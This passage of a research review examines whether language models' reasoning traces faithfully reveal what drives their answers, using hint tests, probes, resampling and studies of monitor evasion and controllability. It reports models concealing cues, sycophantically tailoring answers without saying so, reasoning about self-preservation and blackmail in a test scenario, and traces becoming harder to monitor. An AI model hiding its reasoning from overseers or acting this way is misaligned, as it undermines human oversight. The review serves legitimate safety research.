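Training the judges helped, mainly on responses with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that trained judges rated most important, 55–60% were consequential in responses with wrong answers, but only 8–16% in responses with right ones. Some of this gap may arise because steps that state a wrong final answer are easy to recognize.

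The judges had at most 32 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. But even they may still be limited, because whether a step matters depends on what else the model might have written, which the text doesn't show. In the geometry example, a reader would have to estimate how often the model would have found the sign error anyway.

### Likely to succeed from the first step

Du and colleagues also tracked how value, now defined as the chance of a correct answer, changed over a whole response. They called a response "high throughout" if the model was clearly more likely than not to succeed from every step, including the first. For the smallest model, 24% of responses were high throughout with thinking off, compared with 61% with thinking on. With thinking off, the share rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest.

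Some of the increase with thinking may come from which responses were included. The researchers left out traces longer than 600 steps, which made up 19% of the total and were probably on harder problems. If none of those traces were high throughout, the figure would be about 49% instead of 61%, still twice the figure with thinking off.

The paper's conclusion that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins" goes further than its evidence. The researchers measured the value at the first step by letting the model continue from there, and with thinking on, those continuations include all the thinking the model normally does. A high value at the start therefore means that the model will probably solve the problem if it can think. The model may not have the answer yet, and may still need the rest of the thinking to reach it.

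The five-box puzzle shows the difference. Suppose a model has to track 600 swaps and can do each one reliably if it writes down the new order. It will reach the right final order nearly every time, so the value is close to 100% from the first line, and no line has a noticeable advantage. But if someone cuts the trace off after ten lines, the model has to do the other 590 swaps without writing anything down. If it can only guess, it has a 1 in 120 chance of being right. Du and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model evaluates a logical expression part by part. They accept that a step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage.

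Truncation and resampling therefore answer different questions, and the combination is more informative than either alone:

| State of the trace | Right if the model must answer now | Right if it can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model already has the answer | Usually | Usually |
| It has work left that it does reliably | Rarely | Usually |
| It needs an idea that it may not find | Rarely | Sometimes |
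| It has the answer but often abandons it later | Usually | Less often |

The remaining thinking is unnecessary only in the first case. The rise from 24% to 61% doesn't show how many responses fit that case and how many fit the one in the second row, but it does suggest that when this model succeeds with thinking on, it usually isn't because of one lucky step.

When the models answered wrongly, they were likely to reach that answer from the first step onward in only 1–3% of responses with thinking off and 12% with thinking on. With thinking on, the model moved toward the wrong answer gradually in 59% of wrong responses and in a single step in 24%.

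### When the answer is settled early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a model already has its answer but the text continues as if it didn't. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions and tracked the final answer through each trace in three ways. First, they cut the trace short and made the model answer. Second, they trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from the model's internal state. Third, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and report which answer, if any, the text pointed to.

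On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad exam benchmark whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the reader could tell which answer the text favored. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers computed a score comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose. A score near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the internal state came to contain it.

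| Model | Score on MMLU-Redux | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

These scores are for the probe, and forced answers gave a similar pattern. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for gpt-oss, which had a considerable gap even on hard questions.

In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what people meant by "New World Order". It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. But the probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence from the first step, and its prediction never changed. In another trace, the question was about the output of a line of Python code, and the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both its written answer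 and the probe's prediction switched.

Phrases such as "wait" can reflect real uncertainty in the model. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations were less than half as common per step in these responses as in the others. But within a single trace, they didn't consistently occur near changes in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't assume that a particular "wait" coincides with a change inside the model.

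Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the text continues without revealing an answer the model is already confident of. They trace this behavior to training that rewards right answers and gives the model little reason to be brief or to state its conclusion early, rather than to the pretense the word suggests. The size of the gap between the model's confidence and what the text reveals also depends on the reader, which had instructions to name no answer unless the text pointed to one, so it will lag behind the model on any trace that discusses the options before choosing.

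### Does a probe detect a decision?

A probe may be able to predict a model's final answer before the model has decided on it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that an internal state must also contain whatever the model is about to write, so a probe might succeed just because the model is about to name the option that turns out to be its answer.

One experiment used a synthetic reasoning task to examine the internal states of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model when it was about to mention a wrong option and had not yet named the right one. A probe identified the option about to appear 97% of the time, compared with 23% by chance. A probe trained to find the final answer from the same states was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. In this setting, the internal states contained the next word but no clear sign of the final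 answer.

Han and colleagues found the opposite in a setting closer to that of Boppana and colleagues. They tested a reasoning model on MMLU with a probe that could use the whole trace so far, and the probe detected the final answer much more strongly than the next option. The model, task and type of probe all differed between the two experiments, and an attempt to match them failed, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the findings on MMLU, but it means that a probe's success in one setting is weak evidence about another.

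Changing a model's internal state gives better evidence of an early decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple probe could predict a model's answer before the reasoning began. When the researchers pushed the internal state in the direction the probe had identified, the model changed its answer. When they pushed it toward a wrong answer, the reasoning sometimes contained false facts that supported that answer, and sometimes ended in a conclusion that didn't follow from the earlier steps. An early leaning can therefore shape both the answer and the argument for it. But a strong artificial push may have more effect than the model's ordinary state, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens without one.

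### The point after which the answer stays the same

Models can also settle on an answer partway through their reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off traces after every sentence, made the model answer, and tracked its confidence in that answer. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition math, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. They call the sentence that produces this increase the commitment boundary. The model often settled on other answers for a while before this sentence but rarely changed its answer afterward, although the text still contained a lot of doubt and rechecking.

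Google's gemma-4-26B reached this boundary after 13–23% of its thinking tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The position depended more on the model than on the task. Scalena and colleagues discarded every trace in which the model could answer correctly without thinking, which removed most of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the answer settled from the start. This may explain why difficulty mattered more in Boppana and colleagues' results.

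Scalena and colleagues also changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems by up to 5. In one version, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers in it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary.

| Numbers changed | Answer preserved, changes before the boundary | Answer preserved, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
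| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly mattered more, but the comparison isn't quite even. When the changes came after the boundary, the model could still read an intact derivation, but when they came before it, the model had no other text to correct them with. The boundary sentence may also state the answer, in which case changing its numbers would change the answer directly. The model still made some use of the later text, since it changed its answer in 28% of cases when half of the later numbers were wrong.

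### Steps that have a backup

A step can look unimportant because the model has another way to reach the same answer. In the train problem, the model found the journey time by subtraction and then confirmed it by addition. If someone deleted the addition, the answer would still be 3 hours and 28 minutes. If someone corrupted the subtraction, the model might catch the error when it did the addition. Testing each step separately could therefore make both look unimportant, even though the model may need one of them.

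Suppose each of two independent methods gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the model succeeds if either one works. With both available, it succeeds 99% of the time (1 − 0.1 × 0.1). Removing one method lowers accuracy by 9 points, so neither would meet a 10-point threshold for importance, even though removing both could lower it to nearly zero.

Most of the rechecking after the commitment boundary left the answer unchanged, but even a useful check would leave a correct answer unchanged. To find out whether such checks have any effect, researchers need traces that contain an error, like the one in which the model had misplaced point A.

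Steps that a model almost always takes are also easy to underrate. Imagine that a model writes a certain step 95% of the time and then succeeds in 90% of cases, but succeeds in only 10% when it writes something else. The value just before the step is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86%, so the step's advantage is only 4 points. Compared with the alternatives, though, the step makes a difference of 80 points. Du and colleagues prove the general relationship:

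difference from the alternatives = advantage ÷ (1 − chance of taking the step)

Here that is 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80. Bogdan and colleagues try to measure something close to the difference from the alternatives. That difference is hard to estimate for steps like this because only about 5 of 100 continuations would begin differently.

Removing a sentence may also fail to remove its idea, because the model can write the same idea again later. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until an idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, and counted how many attempts this took. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely affected the decision. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a much larger effect. The standard resampling measure had shown little difference between the effects of different kinds of sentence,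 apparently because removed ideas kept coming back.

The large effect of planning sentences may partly result from the method itself. If the rest of a trace contains no sentence resembling a blackmail plan, the model is unlikely to resort to blackmail, whatever the original sentence contributed. The small effect of the survival sentences is harder to explain this way.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that only a small share of the steps in mathematical traces affect the answer, and that they are mixed in with "decorative" steps that contribute almost nothing. The paper acknowledges that its method is approximate and can miss some causal routes. A step could therefore be labeled decorative only because another step can take its place. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove steps in combination, which quickly requires a lot of computation. A trace of 144 sentences has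 10,296 pairs, and testing them all with 100 continuations each would take about a million continuations.

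## Does the reasoning mention what swayed the answer?

An answer can depend on every step of a trace and still be strongly influenced by something the trace leaves out. If the prompt says that a professor favors option C, a model may write a one-sided argument for C, without mentioning the professor, and then choose C. The argument does lead to the answer, but someone who reads only the trace can't tell why it favors C. Researchers study such omissions with hint tests, in which they know what swayed the answer because they put the hint in the prompt themselves.

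### How a hint test works

Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue pointing to an option it didn't choose. Among the cases where the model switches to that option, they count how many times it acknowledges the cue in its reasoning.

Some of these answers would have changed anyway, because models often answer the same question differently on a second attempt. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without cues. The model got 52 wrong the first time but answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If the second prompt had contained cues to the right answers, a hint test would have counted all 16 answers as swayed by the cue, and their traces as unfaithful for not mentioning it.

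Researchers can estimate how many answers switched to the cued option by chance from the number that switched to uncued options. Suppose a model answers 600 questions with four options each, and every cue points to one of the three options the model didn't originally choose.

| Answer with the cue | Questions |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 410 |
| Moved to the cued option | 150 |
| Moved to one of the two other options | 40 |

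If chance moves spread evenly, each of the two other options received about 20 of them, and so did the cued option. The cue then caused about 130 of the 150 moves to the cued option. If 39 traces mention the cue, this correction raises the mention rate from 26% (39 of 150) to 30% (39 of 130).

METR objects that random changes of answer may not be spread evenly across the options. A model that has ruled out two options will switch mostly between the remaining two. The correction is then too small if the cue points to one of those two, which is especially likely when cues point to right answers.

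Researchers also have to decide what counts as acknowledging a cue. A trace might include the sentence "The professor prefers C, but I'll work it out myself," followed by an argument for C. The cue is mentioned, but only as something that didn't affect the answer. Some tests would count this as acknowledgment, while others require the trace to present the cue as a reason for the answer.

### Mention rates from 2023 to 2026

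*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the positions of the right answers in the worked examples followed a pattern. In others, an authority suggested an answer. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

In April 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised the rates modestly, but the gains leveled off. A model rewarded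 instead for exploiting the cues acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

Models mentioned the cue less often on harder questions. Part of that difference could come from chance, since models guess more on hard questions, and if the cue didn't cause an answer to change, there is no influence to mention. The size of that part depends on how well the correction for chance changes works.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The cue always pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option, which a model is less likely to switch to by chance than the right answer. The answer moved to the option indicated by a written cue in 10,276 cases. Young measured acknowledgment of the cue in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the cue to reach its answer. The second searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and passed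 only the traces without them to three judge models.

| Cue | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgment | Acknowledged, by phrase search and judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
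| Someone gained unauthorized access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth kind of cue moved the target option to the top of the list. It changed few answers, and Young left it out of this comparison.

The results for the professor cue depend heavily on the definition. Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but Sonnet judged that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. The rates based on Sonnet's judgments also varied across models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

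DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit cues, updates to the model and a more lenient judge may explain the gap. METR also found that small changes in how a prompt presents the cue could change the result considerably. A mention rate therefore depends on the cue and the judge as well as the model, so the 25% and 39% figures aren't fixed properties of the two models.

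Young also searched for keywords in the traces and the final answers separately. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing in their answers what they recognized in their reasoning. But the prompt asked for one option, and a short answer leaves little room to explain the choice. Either way, a customer who sees only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgments in the trace.

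### Cues from tools

Models that work as agents also take in information from emails, files and search results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether traces report influences from such sources. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's preference. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call they had written into the conversation.

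They then measured how often the trace included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the preference. This is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. A trace doesn't meet it if it includes the user's politics and then contains arguments for the matching side, but no statement that the answer is being adapted to the user.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for the larger OLMo model. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Difficulty reading the cues doesn't fully explain this, because a gap of 13–14 points remained after the researchers adjusted for the models' own ratings of each text's clarity.

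These percentages cover only answers that match the preference, so the researchers also calculated how often a model follows a preference without saying so:

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose traces state the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of the traces for those answers mention this, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or 30%. On this measure too, every model did 3 to 21 points worse with tool results.

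An answer can match a preference by coincidence. The researchers tested each question with cues favoring each side, so a model that ignored the cues and always took a side would match half of them. They excluded questions on which the model took a firm position without a cue, but a model that was undecided without one could still pick the matching side by chance when given one. Its trace would then mention no tailoring because none had occurred. If tool results sway models less than users' messages do, coincidental matches would make up a larger share of the tool cases and could explain part of the gap.

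Telling the models to name their sources and explain how each had shaped the answer didn't reliably help. With this instruction, the gap between tools and users in how often models adopted a preference without saying so narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

More thinking reduced unstated adoption in some models. For gpt-oss-120b, it fell by 5 to 12 points between medium and high effort, mostly because more traces stated the decision. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change, though its traces also grew much less. Gema and colleagues caution that a longer trace gives the judge more text in which to find a suitable phrase.

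They also tested how much the trace helps a reader detect tailoring. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the prompt and the final answer, with or without the trace, and rated how much the model had tailored its answer to the user. With the trace, its AUROC was 0.71–0.73, where 0.5 is chance. It did almost as well without the trace, which added only 0.01–0.02 when the preference came from the user and no detectable amount when it came from a tool. GPT-4o mini, a weaker reader, gained slightly more from the trace, including on the tool cases.

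### Cues that need no written reasoning

Most hint tests use cues that state the answer outright. A model can use a cue like "the answer is C" without writing anything, so the argument that long series of dependent steps must pass through the text doesn't apply. METR tested whether reasoning traces reveal more when the cue is harder to use.

METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard math problems whose answers are whole numbers. It gave each model only problems the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a right answer almost certainly came from the cue. Some of the 131 cues stated the answer plainly, and others were small puzzles. One puzzle was a note in a software project that gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

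To find out which cues required written reasoning, METR showed each cue on its own and made the model answer immediately. It classed a cue as needing a chain of thought if the model gave the right answer no more than 1% of the time. Every model could immediately use the three cues METR had copied from Anthropic's earlier tests at least 99% of the time.

METR judged the traces by two standards. Under strict faithfulness, the model has to acknowledge in the trace that it used the cue. Under relaxed faithfulness, it can instead show every major step of working out the cue. Suppose the cue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that the number 16 came from multiplying 8 and 2 in a dream, then adds 7 to get 23. This trace fails the strict standard because it is wrong about where the calculation came from, but it passes the relaxed one because it contains the calculation.

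Traces were unreliable by the strict standard, even for difficult cues, but they almost never failed the relaxed one. Among 21,272 responses that used cues needing a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the cue nor showed the steps.

The design made this result likely, because METR had selected cues that the models couldn't work out without writing. The experiment still shows that the models' writing was readable, which the design didn't guarantee. It doesn't show that models report where their information came from, given the failures on the strict standard.

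METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the math problem and the model's reasoning trace and answer, but not the prompt, and asked whether the model had solved the problem or used a cue. The o3 detector correctly identified 99.3% of the responses that used a cue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% of cue use when the cue was so simple that the model didn't need a chain of thought to use it. A trace can therefore reveal that the model used a cue even if the trace never mentions it.

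This success may not carry over to ordinary questions. As METR acknowledges, the responses that used cues were all to problems the model couldn't solve, while the others were to problems it could. A right answer that appears after failed attempts, with no derivation, is easy to spot, but a cue that tipped the model between two answers it could argue for equally well would be much harder to detect.

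METR also wrote a prompt that pushed models to use the cues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time without special instructions. This prompt may have led the models to discuss the cues more than they otherwise would.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied the same question in parallel, in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. According to METR, many of their findings were similar, although they prompted models to reason in their ordinary output rather than studying the traces of reasoning models.

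Many influences that matter in practice are as easy for a model to use as the simple cues. METR expects that traces may not show when a model agrees with a user's opinion or considers a protected characteristic while reviewing a résumé. The preferences in Gema and colleagues' experiments are probably also easy to use, since adapting an answer to someone's politics may take no written reasoning. So METR's results are a good reason not to generalize from simple cues to long calculations, but they give little reassurance about bias.

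### Omission and unfaithfulness

The essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that researchers expect too much of traces. A difficult decision can depend on a huge number of factors, and people leave most of them out when they explain themselves. The essay also points out that nobody knows how a model reached its conclusion, so researchers test something simpler, such as whether the answer depends on anything besides the trace. The answer nearly always does, but that alone doesn't make the trace misleading.

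This is a good reply to anyone who expects a trace to be complete. It works less well against hint tests, which keep only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted option. Once researchers have removed the changes due to chance, the hint caused those that remain. People also leave out decisive influences, but readers need to know about those most when deciding whether to trust an answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make a related distinction between unfaithful and incomplete traces. They ran hint tests on three small models without reasoning training, and at least 80% of the traces behind changed answers didn't mention the cue. They then sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several would mention it. With the professor cue and 16 responses, this chance reached about 90% for Gemma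 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. When the cue was an answer key in tags or black squares marking an option, the chance hardly rose.

They take the rise for the professor cue as a sign that many traces are merely incomplete. But more attempts make at least one mention more likely whenever a response has any chance of mentioning the cue. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A user normally reads one response, and 87% of responses in this example would leave the cue out. The flat results for the other cues are more informative because they show that the models almost never mentioned those cues.

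Their other experiment tested whether a trace that doesn't mention the cue can still carry its influence. They took one trace written without the cue and one written with it, and swapped them between the two prompts. If p(prompt, trace) is the probability of the cued answer, then

direct effect = p(with cue, original trace) − p(no cue, original trace)

indirect effect = p(no cue, trace written with cue) − p(no cue, original trace)

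Suppose the probability is 10% with neither change, 30% when only the prompt contains the cue, and 35% when only the trace comes from the cued prompt. The direct effect is then 20 points and the indirect effect is 25 points.

With the professor cue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and task, meaning that the traces pushed the model toward the cued answer even after the researchers had removed the professor from the prompt. The model used the written argument, but the cue had slanted it. A reader can therefore see which argument led to the answer but not why the model argued that way. When tags in the prompt gave the answer directly, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests that the answer depended less on the argument.

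The 2026 version of the paper adds reasoning models. In it, Zaman and Srivastava say that a trace isn't necessarily unfaithful because it doesn't mention what swayed the answer, though they don't claim that all traces are faithful. Their conclusion holds up, and it is compatible with the warning in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) against treating a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation of a model's decision. That paper estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI. An incomplete explanation can be useful to a researcher who runs further tests, but a doctor who has only the trace may miss whatever decided the answer.

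A mention doesn't prove that a trace is faithful either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tries to make models acknowledge cues more often by pushing their internal states in a chosen direction. The push could draw a model's attention to the cue, so that it both mentions and follows the cue more often. The paper therefore also counts how often models use a cue without acknowledging it. On MMLU, that rate fell from 31% to 5%, but the effect was much smaller on two other benchmarks.

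### Testing whether the stated reasons predict behavior

Researchers can also test a trace without planting a cue, by checking whether the model behaves as its stated reasons imply. In the earlier example, the model called 2,027 prime after six divisions that 2,021 would also pass. If the model says that 2,021 is not prime, its answers must also depend on something the trace left out.

Such tests are called counterfactual because they concern how the model would have answered a different question. A reader can often predict the new answer without any explanation, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a predictor guess twice, first from the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and then with the explanation added. If the predictor is right 60% of the time without the explanation and 70% with it, the explanation's contribution is 10 percentage points.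 *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two stages with both people and judge models as predictors.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes that nobody had planted. Their system samples a model's responses to real prompts, flags an odd behavior, and has an investigating model edit the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program with a function that computes 2 plus a random whole number from 0 to 9. Its explanation gave the range of results as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The program called the function's two inputs "max" and "min". Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b".

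A reader given an explanation such as "I worked through the arithmetic" would have expected the new names to change nothing. It took an experiment to show that the names had misled the model. Karvonen and colleagues ran their main experiments with thinking off, so these results are about ordinary responses, not reasoning traces. When they ran the system on reasoning models, it found many behaviors whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought.

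Counterfactual tests also suggest that hint tests are too narrow. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that helps a second model predict how they would answer changed versions of a question. Karvonen and colleagues report that this method gained 35 points in tests with planted hints but only 2 points on more general benchmarks. A model can apparently learn to disclose planted hints without getting much better at disclosing what else affects its answers.

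A single response cannot reveal this kind of failure. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of sycophancy, where each answer may look reasonable on its own and the problem appears only when someone compares the answers given to users with different opinions. They propose judging a model's descriptions of itself the same way, by whether they match its behavior across related questions. Even a perfect match would not show which internal process the model used, because two different processes can produce the same answers.

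### Comparing the text with internal steps

Interpretability researchers try to examine directly the process that produces a model's answer. When they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that its last digit is 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

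The written method is sound and gives the right answer, but the model didn't use it. The model was trained on many descriptions of how people add and has no evident way to observe its own calculation. It wrote this explanation afterwards, for a sum it could do without writing anything, so the example is weak evidence about traces in which each line supplies a number for the next.

Another example is closer to a hint test. A user asked the same model to solve a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and mentioned having got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, but it wrote down 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. The researchers traced the 0.8 back to the user's 4, which means the model had worked backwards to find the value it needed. The written steps look like an ordinary calculation. A reader could find the error by checking the cosine,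 but couldn't tell from the text that it came from the user's answer.

These are individual examples from a model without reasoning training, and the tracing method captures only part of what the network computes. Evidence from larger samples is less detailed. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens on traces that didn't mention the professor and found words related to the cue in the model's internal states, often where the model was about to state an answer or begin a numbered step. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can lean toward an answer before it starts writing, but it doesn't show what caused the leaning. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also found this early leaning.

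Tools that describe a model's internal states are also not yet a practical substitute for reading the text. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three such tools and asked it whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. The predictor did no better with any of the tools than it did from reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never stated that one caused the other. For one tool, a judge model found an explicit causal statement in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit did change the behavior.

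## How do a model's design and training change what its reasoning reveals?

How much a trace reveals depends partly on the model's design and training. A more capable model may need to write less down, and training can change what a model writes without changing how it reaches its answers. OpenAI's November 2026 study measured these two effects separately, the first as unwritten reasoning and the second as controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about what its trace says. The researchers regard both measures as imperfect proxies for how informative a trace is, but they expect traces to reveal less as models become more capable.

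### Predicting text better

OpenAI found that models reason better without writing if their base models have lower perplexity. A base model is the network as it stands after pretraining. Perplexity measures how much a text surprises it, as Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) put it in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

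perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If it gives every token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. The lowest possible perplexity is 1.

Lower perplexity is plausibly linked to unwritten reasoning because people often leave out steps when they write. For example, the sentence "The train left at 9:47 and arrived at 13:15, so the journey took 3 hours and 28 minutes" doesn't show the subtraction. A network that hasn't memorized the answer can give "28" a high probability only by doing the subtraction internally. Pretraining rewards such calculations because they lower perplexity.

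In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also describes a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures, as OpenAI has. A correlation across generations of models can't establish the cause, because newer models often differ in size, training data and architecture as well as in perplexity.

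### Using the same layers more than once

OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. The looped transformer, a design also known as recurrent depth, should in principle do so. It sends each token through some of its layers several times, instead of once as in an ordinary transformer, by feeding the output of the last layer in the loop back into the first.

If a network has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 four times, each token goes through 40 + 4 × 20 = 120 layers in sequence. This takes more computing time than running each layer once, but the network still stores weights for only 60 layers.

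The loop lets a result from a late layer return to an earlier one without the model writing anything. This weakens the argument of Korbak and colleagues that long chains of dependent steps have to pass through the text. The internal state that passes through the loop is also much harder to read than a token. It consists of thousands of numbers, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information.

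How much reasoning a loop can hide depends on how many times it runs. A network that loops a fixed number of times still has a fixed depth, so the theoretical limits on problems like the five-box puzzle still apply. Those limits would no longer hold if the network could loop as often as the problem required, and it could then in principle track a very long list of swaps without writing down any arrangements.

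### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. The report cited an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development, according to the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*. It said the technique makes models reveal less of their thinking, though this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra. Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes the reporting. The company does say that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says this was unintended.

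Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That could describe either an ordinary network with more layers or one that loops through its layers twice. But it limits how much a loop could matter. GPT-4 could reach twice its depth by writing one intermediate token, although it would have to fit the intermediate result into that token.

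The two sides therefore agree that Astra's traces reveal less than those of earlier models, but disagree about why. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to direct training pressure on the trace. *Astra is hard to monitor* treats the use of recurrent depth as established and accepts that the amount is small, but it argues that greater capability alone cannot explain so large a decline. According to the paper, Astra's general ability would have suggested that the model could, without writing anything out, solve problems that take a person 5 to 9 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's early estimate was about 30 minutes, and its December report put the figure at 40.

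That gap is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the institute warned that Astra might have seen some test problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning turned off. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. OpenAI published such evaluations for Astra, but the public still can't tell whether the model has a loop.

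### Control over the text

OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. Suppose a user asks a model whether 2,027 is prime and tells it not to use the word "divide" in its reasoning. A model with low controllability will probably use the word anyway, but a more controllable one will write the same steps without it.

OpenAI's models have changed quickly in this respect. According to company figures quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. But controllability doesn't simply follow general ability. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) reported in October that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its trace than any current model. Nobody knew it had this much control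 when Google released it, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

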